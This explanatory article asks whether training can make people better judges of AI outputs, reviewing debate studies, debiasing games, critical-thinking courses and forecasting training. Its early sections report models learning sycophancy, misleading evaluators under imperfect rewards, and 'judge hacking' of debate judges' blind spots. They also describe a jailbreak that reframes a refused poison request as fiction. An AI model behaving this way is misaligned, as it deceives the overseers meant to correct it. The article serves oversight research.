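# Can training make people better judges of AI outputs?

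## What human overseers of AI do, and what training them would have to achieve

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rely on people to judge what the models produce. Some of these judgements are used to check a model before release, and others to train the next version to produce more of what the judges approved. An *overseer* is anyone whose judgement helps to train, test or check an AI system. Models increasingly take on tasks that overseers cannot easily check, and methods for supervising them anyway are called *scalable oversight*. These methods usually change the overseer's task, for example by having an AI assistant point out possible errors or having two AIs debate the answer. Training instead tries to make the overseer a better judge. Psychologists have tried it for decades on forecasters, journal reviewers and people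 whose task is to detect lies, but there is much less evidence about people who judge AI.

### Raters, red-teamers and debate judges

A *rater* scores or compares AI outputs, often to produce training data. Suppose a user writes that Sydney is surely the capital of Australia. One reply warmly agrees, and another explains that the capital is Canberra. The rater can easily pick the better reply. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a harder case, in which a model writes code and the people judging it cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

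A *red-teamer* deliberately searches a system for harmful or faulty behaviour. For example, a red-teamer might ask a chatbot how to make a poison, be refused, and ask again for a scene in a crime novel. If the chatbot then writes a recipe, the red-teamer has to decide whether it is dangerous or only sounds dangerous. A wrong judgement either wastes engineers' time on a false alarm or leaves a real flaw unfixed. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, uses outside workers for both rating and red-teaming. A passage from its Claude Opus 4.8 documentation, reproduced by ConductAtlas, lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing among their tasks.

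A *debate judge* reads an argument between two AI systems and decides which of them is defending the true answer. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or merely supported exploratory research. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, and the judges were not experts. Across all topics, debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but they still chose the false claim more than 40% of the time.

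### Why errors grow when a model trains on them

A mistake in checking a single finished answer affects only that answer, but mistakes in judging answers during training can change how the model answers in future. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then shifts towards answers with high predicted reward. Random errors do little harm because they tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but the reward model learns systematic ones. If most raters prefer a confident tone, for example, it learns to score confident answers higher.

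Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how such a leaning grows. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief. The Bradley-Terry model, the usual model of preference, sets the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward. Ideal training then multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where β measures how hard training pushes for reward, and rescales the results to sum to one.

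Training can turn a mild preference among raters into the model's usual behavior. Suppose raters prefer a reply that endorses a mistake to one that corrects it 60% of the time, and nothing else about the replies affects the reward. The reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of an endorsing reply by 1.5 to the power β. If the model initially endorsed the mistake in 20% of its replies, it will do so in 27% of them at β = 1, 65% at β = 5 and 94% at β = 10.

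Real answers differ in many ways, so the leaning may not favour the mistake. To see how often it does, Shapira and colleagues took prompts in which a user voices a false belief, generated 64 endorsing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the endorsing replies earned the higher average reward. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the share of sycophantic replies rose on the prompts where reward favoured endorsement and fell on the others. The experiment measured reward models, not human raters. The link to raters is based on the mathematics and on earlier evidence that people tend to prefer answers matching a user's views.

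*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training a model on an ordinary, imperfect reward with training it on a perfect one, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Human approval rose far more under the imperfect reward, and so did the rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers. The model therefore seems to have learned to persuade people of false things because of flaws in the reward, not because of training as such. In debate, researchers use the term *judge hacking* for an AI learning to win the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors.

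An overseer's average error rate is a poor guide to safety. A judge might err on only one in a hundred of the questions people normally ask, but *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a 2025 post from UK AISI, warns that trained debaters may concentrate on questions unlike these, most of which the judge gets wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that when AI systems do research under optimisation pressure, the mistakes that remain are mostly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Hiring more raters and checking that they agree offers limited protection because, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) stresses, people who work under the same conditions may share the same bias.

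Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list five bottlenecks in human supervision: biased and context-sensitive judgement, conflicting values, limited attention and throughput, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and lack of the expertise needed to verify an answer. Training overseers could plausibly help with only some of these. A course might well reduce bias, but no course will settle a conflict of values or quickly give a rater a chemist's expertise.

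### The superjudge proposal

The idea of training overseers for AI goes back at least to *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI. Their main concern was debate, which they hoped would let judges reach answers they could never have found alone. In their example, an AI assistant is helping someone choose a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know everything about Alaska and Bali, only to follow the argument to a point that a person can check.

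Whether debate helps depends on the judge. It will improve the judgment of someone who starts out biased but gives way when a debater exposes the bias, but it will harm the judgment of someone who happily accepts any evidence for a favourite conclusion, because a debater's best strategy is then to supply that evidence. Irving and Askell therefore described debate as an amplifier, and conjectured that it works with judges above some threshold of ability and fails with those below it.

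Majority voting provably has a threshold of this kind, at 50% individual accuracy. With 25 judges who err independently, the majority is right about 85% of the time if each judge is right 60% of the time, but only about 15% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Nobody has a comparable theorem about real people judging debates, and Irving and Askell call their threshold model "only intuition". They add that the zone between success and failure could be very wide, or that the threshold could differ so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. If there is a threshold, an average gain from training is hard to interpret without knowing where the judges started, because the same five points of accuracy could take one judge past the threshold and leave another as exploitable as before.

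Irving and Askell took their model for improving judges from forecasting. The Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, had identified "superforecasters", amateurs who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Much of their skill came from particular methods of thought, and it improved with practice and improved further in teams. Even brief training helped ordinary forecasters. Irving and Askell proposed looking for "superjudges" in the same way, by selecting people, training them, or assembling them into groups. They set out seven questions for social scientists.

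1. How well do people judge debates with no training at all?
2. Can one tell good judges from bad ones?
3. Does judging ability generalise across domains?
4. Can training make people better judges, and which kind works best?
5. Which sorts of question do people answer more reliably?
6. Do some restrictions on debaters make debates easier to judge?
7. How can people work together to judge better?

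Training can make people better judges of AI outputs only if the skill carries over between domains. Practice needs feedback, so the experimenters must know the answers to the practice questions. But debate is meant to settle questions for which nobody has an independent answer. If somebody had one, as Irving and Askell observe, developers could train the model on it directly, without a judge. So every course for overseers uses practice material that differs from the real work in at least this respect, and is useful only if the skill carries over to that work.

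The analogy between forecasting and overseeing AI is limited. Tournament forecasters eventually learn what happened, while overseers of advanced AI may never learn whether their verdicts were right. An AI in training also adapts to its judges, unlike an election, which doesn't adapt to its forecasters. If a course corrects one weakness in the judges, the model may just learn to exploit another.

### Near and far transfer

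Psychologists use the term *transfer* for applying a trained skill to material unlike the training material. Transfer is *near* if the new task resembles the old one and *far* if it does not. For a rater who has practised finding errors in short Python programs, finding errors in short programs in a similar language would be near transfer, and finding a false premise in a legal argument would be far transfer. No sharp line separates the two, and we learn little from a study that reports transfer unless we know how different its second task was from the first.

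Knowledge and judging ability may also transfer differently between subjects. Irving and Askell grant that expertise often fails to generalise, so a good chemist may not be a good historian. They suggest that the ability to evaluate arguments might transfer further, since a contradiction is a flaw in any subject. This is an attractive hypothesis, but they offer no evidence for it. Carro and colleagues tested whether a debate on one point improved people's answers to a related question on the same topic, and found no statistically significant gain. Even a clear gain would have shown only that people had changed their minds about supersonic aircraft, not that they had become better judges.

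### How sure, and how often right

Besides choosing the better output, overseers can state how confident they are. UK AISI raises the possibility of giving more weight to confident ratings when training the AI, or less weight to raters whose confidence is unreliable. Stated confidence helps only if it is related to how often the rater is right. *Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove right. For example, about 80% of the claims to which a well-calibrated person gives 80% are true. *Resolution* is how well a person's probabilities separate events that happen from those that do not.

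The *Brier score* reflects both. For each forecast, subtract the outcome (1 if the thing was true, 0 if not) from the stated probability and square the result, then average over all forecasts. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. (Some tournaments also add the squared error on the opposite outcome, which doubles every figure.)

Suppose an AI gives three answers, and the first two are right and the third is wrong. Ana gives each answer a two-thirds chance of being right. Ben gives them chances of 90%, 80% and 30%.

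- Ana's score is (0.11 + 0.11 + 0.44)/3, or about 0.22.
- Ben's score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09)/3, or about 0.05.

Ana is perfectly calibrated, because two-thirds of the answers were right, but she is useless as a rater, because her probabilities do not separate the good answers from the bad one. Ben's probabilities do separate them, so his score is better. In the standard decomposition, the Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a term for the uncertainty of the questions themselves. Ana's score is 0 − 0 + 0.22 = 0.22, and Ben's is 0.05 − 0.22 + 0.22 = 0.05. Three forecasts are far too few to establish anybody's calibration, but the example shows how a course could make people well calibrated by teaching them what share of answers is usually right, without making them better at recognising which answers are right.

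### Suspicion and discernment

Overseers who give plain verdicts face the same trap, and here it is easier to fall into. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for this problem, assumes that every answer gives the rater some impression that something is wrong. Flawed answers give a stronger impression on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. The rater flags every answer whose impression is stronger than some cut-off. *Discernment*, the ability to tell good outputs from bad ones, corresponds to the distance between the two groups. *Response bias*, a general leaning towards accepting or rejecting, corresponds to the position of the cut-off. *Can we trust the judge*, a proposal for experiments on debate, suggests modelling debate judges this way.

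A rater has two scores. "Hits" are the share of flawed answers the rater flags, and "false alarms" are the share of sound answers the rater flags.

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −0.5 [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A rater with a d′ of zero cannot tell flawed outputs from sound ones, and a higher d′ means better discernment. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means the rater flags them readily.

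Suppose a rater takes a course on spotting errors. Before the course, the rater flags 60% of flawed answers and 20% of sound ones. Afterwards, the rater flags 75% of flawed answers and 35% of sound ones. The last column shows what a real improvement might have looked like.

| | Before | After | A real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Sound answers flagged | 20% | 35% | 20% |
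| d′ (discernment) | 1.09 | 1.06 | 1.52 |
| c (response bias) | +0.29 | −0.14 | +0.08 |
| Accuracy, half of answers flawed | 70% | 70% | 77.5% |

The course's organisers could truthfully report that the rater now catches a quarter more flaws. But the rater is flagging more answers overall and is no better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. The rater's d′ has slipped from 1.09 to 1.06, and accuracy on an even mix of the two is unchanged. If only 100 of 1,000 answers are flawed, the rater catches 15 more flaws than before but raises 135 more false alarms, and accuracy falls from 78% to 66%.

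Extra suspicion can still be useful where missing a flaw does far more harm than a false alarm. But telling raters to flag anything doubtful might produce it in a minute, without a course. A test that contains only flawed answers can't be used to distinguish skill from suspicion, because a rater who flags everything gets full marks.

Anyone who claims that a course produces better overseers therefore has to show three things. The first is that people got better at telling good outputs from bad ones, rather than only becoming more suspicious or more trusting. The second is that the gain lasted, since overseers go on working for months after the course ends. The third is that it transferred to material unlike the exercises, including answers from a model that has had time to learn what its judges miss.

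## Debiasing training and its tests outside the laboratory

A cognitive bias is a tendency to err in a predictable direction. *Confirmation bias*, for example, is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to interpret ambiguous evidence as supporting it. A rater who expects a chatbot's answer to be right may check only the steps that look right. Debiasing training is meant to weaken such biases without teaching anything about the subjects people will later judge. If it worked, a company could train its overseers once and then have them judge code, legal arguments or medical advice.

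In early tests, people often learned to avoid a bias on the problems they had practised but fell for it again on new ones. PsyPost reports that Daniel Kahneman, who won a Nobel prize for work on biased judgement, told an interviewer in 2018 that very long training might teach people to reason when something cues them to, but that "the world doesn't provide cues". A fair test therefore has to measure people's judgement when nothing reminds them of the training.

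### Two detective games

The most influential training programme of this kind uses computer games. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested two of them in *Debiasing Decisions*. An American intelligence research agency funded the work and had picked six biases that affect intelligence analysts. Each game took about an hour and dealt with three of the biases. In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbour, Terry Hughes, whose employer has committed fraud. The game has three levels, which all follow the same steps.

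1. The player makes choices on limited evidence, in situations that tempt people into the biases.
2. Experts define the biases, give examples from professional life and suggest ways to avoid them.
3. The player gets personal feedback on how biased the choices in that level were.
4. The player works through practice problems and learns at once whether each answer was biased.

Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) later used the same game and describe one of its lessons in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. A cook replaces the usual ingredients in a cake with honey, margarine and brown flour, and the cake still turns out well. To test whether the honey was the reason, many people would bake another cake with honey. Players learn to leave the honey out and keep everything else the same, because only that test could show that the honey was not the reason.

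Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to play a game or watch a half-hour video that covered the same three biases. The first game and video covered confirmation bias, the *bias blind spot* (thinking oneself less biased than one's peers) and the *fundamental attribution error* (attributing people's behavior to their character when their situation explains it better). The second game and video covered three other biases, including *anchoring* (giving too much weight to the first figure one hears). Test scores ran from 0 (no biased answers) to 100 (only biased answers). The table gives the average drop from the pre-training score.

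| | Game, straight after | Game, at follow-up | Video, straight after | Video, at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three biases (follow-up at 8 weeks) | 46% | 35% | 19% | 20% |
| Second three biases (follow-up at 12 weeks) | 32% | 24% | 26% | 19% |

These are big effects for an hour of training. Psychologists usually express such effects in standard deviations, using Cohen's *d* (different from the d′ of signal detection), and by convention call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The first game's effect on confirmation bias alone was 1.09 right after play and 0.58 eight weeks later.

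Practice at avoiding biases reduced bias much more than knowledge of biases did. Straight after the first session, people who had watched the video scored higher on recognising the biases and telling them apart than people who had played the game (69 out of 100, against 59), but they gave more biased answers.

The training also had some effect on forms of confirmation bias that the game did not teach. The test covered six forms, and the game taught three of them. Immediately after play, scores had improved about equally on the untaught forms (an effect of 0.79) and the taught ones (0.78). Eight weeks later, the effect was 0.65 on the untaught forms and 0.24 on the taught ones, although the two did not differ significantly after Morewedge and colleagues adjusted for starting scores. If players had only memorised solutions to the practice problems, one would expect larger gains on the taught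 forms.

But some of the improvement may come from taking the same kind of test again. Everyone in these experiments got some training, so they show that the games beat the videos on most measures, but not how much people would have improved with neither. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) describes an experiment by Rhodes and colleagues in which one group watched a video unrelated to bias. Eight weeks later, that group also gave fewer biased answers than it had right after the video. The drop was smaller than the one the games produced, so practice at the test probably accounts for only part of the improvement.

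### The racing case

All these tests made it more or less obvious to people that someone was examining their reasoning. Sellier and colleagues tested whether the first game would change a decision that people did not connect with it. HEC Paris, a business school, offered the game to its graduate students as free training in managerial decision-making, and students signed up for any session over a 20-day period. In one of their ordinary courses, a different teacher gave them a business case that the syllabus had not announced.

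In the case, each student runs a motor-racing team and must decide whether to race or withdraw. Withdrawing has a certain and substantial cost. Racing pays well unless the engine fails. One graph shows the temperatures at which the engine has failed, with no clear pattern. A second graph, with a different scale, shows the temperatures of the races without a failure. Students must combine the two graphs to see that the engine is almost certain to fail in the cold of race day. The case is based on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after taking off on an unusually cold morning.

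Sellier and colleagues analyzed 290 students after excluding 26 who might have already known the case. Among the 108 who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The difference of 13.4 percentage points was statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from an 8% to a 67% reduction in the odds of racing.

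Sellier and colleagues first wrote in their abstract that trained students were 29% less likely to choose the inferior option. The abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* on the journal's website now gives 19%, which is correct, since 13.4 is 18.6% of 72.2. *Debiasing Your Decisions*, a news summary from the journal's publisher, the Association for Psychological Science, still gives 29%. Korteling and colleagues use 19% but at one point mistake it for the share of students in whom the training transferred.

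Sellier and colleagues concluded that the effect had not faded, but their data are also consistent with an effect that had mostly disappeared after six weeks. Of the students who had played within the previous 11 days, 56.8% raced, compared with 63.2% of those who had played at least 43 days earlier. The difference was not significant. But the later group had only 57 students, and its rate was only 9 points below that of the untrained students. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size with so few people.

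### Who signed up early

Whether students were trained before the case depended on the session they signed up for, not on random assignment. Students who chose early sessions may well have differed from those who chose later ones. One possible sign of this is that trained students averaged 2.44 out of 3 on the cognitive reflection test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, while untrained students averaged 2.18. The game may have made students more reflective, but more reflective students may also have signed up sooner.

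Sellier and colleagues offered two pieces of evidence that the students who trained early were not simply better decision-makers to begin with. First, scores on the reflection test did not predict who chose to race, and adjusting for them, along with grades, gender, work experience and English, barely changed the result. Second, they looked only at students who had played shortly before or shortly after the case, reasoning that people who sign up for dates close together are probably much alike. If early players were simply better decision-makers, the gap between trained and untrained students should have shrunk in these groups, but it grew. Among the 50 students who played within a day of the case, 50.0% of the trained and 85.7% of the untrained chose to race.

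The second reply is better, and it makes it rather unlikely that sign-up dates explain the whole effect. It is not conclusive, because with 50 students the true gap could be anywhere from about 6 to about 54 points, and Sellier and colleagues had not registered their analyses in advance.

### Caution or better reasoning

A harder problem with the racing case, which randomisation would not have fixed, is that the right answer was also the cautious one. A student who took from the game only a vague sense that things go wrong more often than one thinks would have been more likely to withdraw, and so to get the case right, without comparing the graphs. The training would then have changed the student's response bias without improving their discernment.

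Sellier and colleagues tested this possibility by adjusting for how confident students were in their decisions. Trained students were less confident, but the effect of training remained, and was just about significant, after the adjustment. This is a weak test because a cautious manager can be quite confident that pulling out is wise.

In their written reasons, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained students did, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07. They gave slightly more arguments against it, but that difference was not significant. They also paid no more attention to temperature, the one fact that determined the answer. Sellier and colleagues mention this in a footnote and take it to mean that both groups read the case with equal care. It also means there is no sign that trained students looked harder for the evidence that would have proved them wrong, which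 is what the game was supposed to teach. As Sellier and colleagues warn, however, students may have written these reasons to justify decisions they had already made.

A second version of the case, in which the graphs showed that cold was harmless, would have made it much clearer whether the game taught students to read the evidence or just to be cautious. If it taught caution, trained students would have withdrawn more often from that race too, instead of racing as the evidence supported.

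Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026) included a check of this sort in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, though for a much longer course. They followed 113 American undergraduates through a semester of critical thinking and compared them with 284 who took other philosophy classes. The course taught five rules, including that a correlation alone does not establish a cause. Students first saw an easy example, such as someone who blames a chocolate bar for the next day's acne, and committed themselves to the rule. For the rest of the semester, the teacher brought up cases where it was harder to see that the rule applied, in subjects as different as capital punishment and exercise.

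At the start and end of the semester, students read short arguments and rated how much support the facts gave the conclusion, from 1 (none) to 7 (very strong). One argument was that a law had cut crime in Moldova, since crime fell by 3% after the law took effect. Bishop and colleagues also included two sound arguments to check whether the course had just made students sceptical of everything.

| | Trained, before | Trained, after | Untrained, before | Untrained, after |
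|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound argument about a cause | 4.34 | 2.73 | 4.54 | 4.65 |
| Sound argument about a cause | 4.21 | 3.97 | 4.15 | 4.24 |
| Unsound argument about a choice | 5.38 | 2.24 | 5.38 | 5.65 |
| Sound argument about a choice | 6.10 | 5.88 | 6.17 | 6.12 |

Before the course, the trained students found the sound argument about a cause slightly less convincing than the unsound one. Afterwards they rated the sound argument 1.24 points higher than the unsound one, while the untrained students still found the unsound one more convincing. The trained students' ratings of the sound arguments fell slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, so they seem to have become better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

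Sixteen months later, Bishop and colleagues tested the students again with new questions. The trained students still rated the sound argument about a cause above the unsound one, but by only 0.29 points, while the untrained students rated it 0.81 points below. Only 28 of the 113 trained students took this last test, and they may have been more motivated than the rest. Students had also chosen their own courses, and a member of the research team taught the critical thinking classes. Every test presented facts followed by a conclusion and had only one question for each rule. The study is therefore good evidence that a long course can teach people to tell some good arguments from bad ones, but weaker evidence that they do so when nobody has laid the argument out for them.

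### National risk analysts

Overseers of AI are often experienced professionals rather than students. In *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025) tested debiasing training on people whose job is to judge evidence. At a conference in 2022, they recruited more than half of the analysts who assess threats such as floods, pandemics and nuclear accidents for an unnamed European government. They also gave the training to master's students in related subjects, and got complete results from 56 analysts and 116 students.

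The training took about 40 minutes. People heard a short scripted lecture on biases and then worked as a group through the racing case, which had been the test in Paris. Before and after the training, they answered questions that measured confirmation bias, some about national risks and some about other topics. Analysts and students both gave fewer biased answers after the training, and they improved by about the same amount. But analysts still gave the biased answer to more than 35% of the questions, and students to more than 45%.

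This study had no untrained control group, since the students had the same lecture and exercise as the other participants. It measured only a change from before to after training, within a single sitting, and several things besides training could cause one. Participants had already seen one set of such questions, and after 40 minutes of hearing about confirmation bias, they would have a fair idea of what the second set was testing. Half the participants got the two sets in the opposite order, which rules out the second set being easier as an explanation, but not practice or guessing the purpose. Heerma van Voss and colleagues suggest that the benefit would carry over to real risk assessments, but they base this on the Paris experiment, so the suggestion is no stronger than that experiment.

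After the training, people were also slightly less inclined to think they were less biased than others. But changes in their scores for this belief were unrelated to changes in their bias scores. This matters for anyone who hopes to make overseers better by making them humbler.

### The trials taken together

The game experiments come from a small circle of researchers, but a broader review also found that debiasing training helps. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 students. For 41 of the trials, the reviewers could pool results on how often students committed a bias. Training reduced bias by an average of 0.26 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, 95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.39). An effect of that size would lift a typical student past about 60% of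 untrained students, instead of 50%.

Even this may be too generous, because Swaryandini and colleagues judged that every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in its design or reporting could have distorted the result. They also found some sign of publication bias, so trials with disappointing results may never have been published. They say it is still an open question whether students who do better on the targeted tasks make better decisions outside the classroom.

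The pooled effect is about a quarter of the 1.09 that Morewedge and colleagues measured for confirmation bias straight after their first game. Part of the gap comes from study design, because a comparison with an untrained group subtracts whatever people gain from taking the test twice, while a before-and-after comparison does not. The evidence also conflicts on whether training reduces confirmation bias. In *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, an account for general readers, members of the review team write that it "proved almost impossible to budge through education", while overconfidence responded well to training with good feedback. The racing case and the first detective game seem to show that training can reduce confirmation bias. Either the games do something that most classroom teaching does not, or the measures in those studies captured something narrower than confirmation bias.

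Michael Noetel, a member of the team, said in a University of Queensland (2025) press release that hands-on practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what a bias is. That agrees with the difference between the games and the videos, and with the design of Bishop and colleagues' course. But his claim is firmer than the review itself, which calls for more research on which teaching methods work best.

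Korteling and colleagues found few studies that tested whether the effects of debiasing training last. Their search turned up 23 articles that properly studied ways of reducing cognitive biases, and 12 of them tested people at least two weeks after training, which is still a short delay for an overseer who has to go on judging for months. Eleven of the 12 used games or videos, and they dealt with much the same biases. The longest delays were about three months. Korteling and colleagues think studies of a year or more are necessary.

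They were stricter still about transfer, counting a study only if it secretly measured what people did in a realistic situation unlike the training. Only the racing study passed. Another of the 12 studies shows why this strictness matters. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, taught 154 people about ten biases, some of them through analogies between different situations, and tested them four weeks later. The analogies improved a combined score on four statistical biases but had no significant effect on any single bias. Yet 58% of the people who had learned about the statistical biases by analogy remembered deciding something differently because of it. People's reports that a course has changed them are not worth much unless somebody also checks their decisions.

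Korteling and colleagues suspect that the students in Paris had learned a specific trick. The game taught them to test a hypothesis by looking for evidence against it, and the case gave them a hypothesis to test. This skill may not reduce the wider tendency to notice, remember and trust whatever fits one's views. The worry is fair, but a trick that works in a new setting without a reminder is still useful. Researchers were debating how far such tricks transfer long before these studies.

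### Is there a general skill to train?

John Sweller, an educational psychologist, holds that good thinking is mostly a matter of knowing the subject. On this view, a programmer spots a bug because they have read many programs, and no separate skill of critical thinking would help them find a flaw in a chemist's argument. If so, a course in general reasoning for overseers would largely waste their time, and companies should hire programmers to judge code and chemists to judge chemistry.

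A good deal of evidence suggests that expertise does not always prevent bias, and Morewedge and colleagues cite some of it to explain why earlier training had disappointed. Weather forecasters, who are very good at estimating the chance of rain, are overconfident about general knowledge. Philosophers trained in logic are as inconsistent about similar moral dilemmas as other academics. Doctors, like patients, judge a treatment differently depending on whether they hear its survival rate or its death rate.

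The best-known evidence on the other side comes from *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems* (Fong, Krantz and Nisbett, 1986). Fong and colleagues argued that people already have a rough grasp of the law of large numbers, the principle that a large sample is a better guide than a small one, and that because this grasp isn't tied to any one subject, formal teaching should improve it across many. In their experiments, brief laboratory sessions on the principle led people to use statistical reasoning more often and more skillfully on everyday problems.

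The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society* gives the example of someone who has a superb first meal at a restaurant and is disappointed on going back. The statistical explanation is that a superb meal is partly luck, so the next one will usually be worse. The diner might instead suppose that the chef has left. People learned to reason statistically about such problems in less than an hour, even when the training discussed coloured balls in urns rather than restaurants.

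The effects were modest where the setting was more natural. Bishop and colleagues calculate that Fong and colleagues' students improved by between 0.26 and 0.48 standard deviations on two problems about sport after a whole university course in statistics. Years of study may do more. *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, by Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, compared graduate training in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. It found large effects on everyday reasoning from psychology and medicine, which both use statistics constantly. The risk analysts provide further but weaker evidence. They were less prone to confirmation bias than the students even on questions unrelated to risk, which Heerma van Voss and colleagues had not expected. But a government had picked the analysts as experts, and it may have picked people who were already careful thinkers.

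Sweller could answer that the law of large numbers is itself a piece of statistical knowledge. That seems right, and it makes part of the dispute one about words. The value of a piece of knowledge for training depends on how many problems it helps with, and the law of large numbers helps with a great many. For example, a rater who knows it will not conclude that a chatbot is reliable at arithmetic because it got three sums right.

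Advice such as "look for evidence that you are wrong" applies even more widely, but it depends more on what else a person knows. In the racing case, everything that could prove a student wrong was in two graphs that any business student can read. An overseer judging a long program or a medical recommendation often has to know the subject well to recognise such evidence. Debiasing training may lead the overseer to look for flaws, but the experiments give no reason to think it would help someone who lacks the knowledge to recognise them.

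## One hour of training in a forecasting tournament

Forecasting tournaments allow a longer test of training than a single business case does, because researchers can train people, let them make predictions for months, and score every prediction against what happened. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran four yearly tournaments on world politics between 2011 and 2015. The Good Judgment Project, one of five university-based teams that competed, also ran experiments on its own forecasters, including a randomised test of a training module that took less than an hour.

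The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and blogs. Most were men, and about two-thirds had done some graduate study. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the project randomly assigned them to training or no training. Each year, the forecasters got 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. They chose which questions to answer, gave probabilities, and could revise them until each question closed. The project paid them for taking part, not for being right, but they could see their scores and rank.

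The tournament used the doubled version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2. Someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Each forecast stood until the forecaster changed it, and a person's score for a question was the average of their daily scores over the days they had a forecast standing. Because people could pick easy questions, Chang and colleagues measured how far each person's score on a question was from the average for that question, in standard deviations, and then averaged these standardised scores for each person. A negative result means the person did better than others who answered the same questions.

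### What the module taught

The main lesson was to begin with a *comparison class*, a set of similar cases, and ask how often the event happens in it. That frequency is the *base rate*. Chang and colleagues give the example of Iraq in 2003, when American intelligence agencies were confident it had weapons of mass destruction. At the time, about 26 of the world's 194 countries had such weapons (13%), as did 3 of the 18 in the Middle East (17%). To get from 17% to 95%, an analyst would need evidence that is about 95 times more likely if the weapons exist than if they don't.

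Trainees also learned to average independent estimates, to use statistical models where they existed, to revise a forecast only as much as new evidence justified, and to watch for biases such as overconfidence. The module changed from year to year. In the first year, some trainees instead learned to imagine best and worst cases and question their assumptions. From the third year, the training included advice from political science, such as identifying the powerful players and what they want. The project summarized the final list with the acronym CHAMPS KNOW.

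### The gain in each year

Trained forecasters scored better than untrained ones in all four years. The last column of the table gives the gap as a number of standard deviations across forecasters, calculated from Chang and colleagues' figures.

| | Untrained: people, Brier score | Trained: people, Brier score | Reported gain | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, probability training | 152, 0.42 | 119, 0.38 | 10% | 0.5 |
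| Year 1, scenario training | 152, 0.42 | 113, 0.38 | 11% | 0.5 |
| Year 2 | 194, 0.39 | 205, 0.34 | 12% | 0.6 |
| Year 3 | 116, 0.34 | 97, 0.32 | 6% | 0.3 |
| Year 4 | 131, 0.38 | 102, 0.35 | 7% | 0.3 |

The paper's text swaps the "trained" and "untrained" labels for year 4, so the untrained group appears to have done better. The results table gives standardised averages of −0.01 for untrained and −0.08 for trained forecasters, which agrees with the reported gain of 7%. The abstract reports gains of 6 to 11%, but the gain in year 2 was 12%.

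The gains are modest in practical terms. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave 56% to the outcome that then happened would score about 0.39, while one who always gave it 59% would score about 0.34. But it's impressive that such a short course made any difference months later, on questions that nobody had written at the time of the course.

Training helped people separate events that happen from those that don't, in addition to making them less overconfident. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, split the scores from the first two years into calibration and resolution, which reflects this ability to separate events. Both improved with training, and the statistical evidence was stronger for resolution.

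### Other explanations for the gain

The untrained group got nothing in place of the module, so training may have worked partly by making people take the task more seriously. A commenter on an online forum raised this worry in *Is the one-hour training module publicly available?*. Trained people revised their forecasts more often than untrained people, making 1.58 forecasts per question against 1.35 in year 1, and 4.27 against 1.90 in year 3. Frequent revision helps because the score covers every day a forecast stands. But Mellers and colleagues found a benefit of training even after adjusting for how often people revised and when they first answered. Among people who worked alone, those with probability training already scored better in the first week of a question (0.40 against 0.44 in year 1, where lower is better). In year 4, trained people reported spending no more time on forecasting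 than untrained people.

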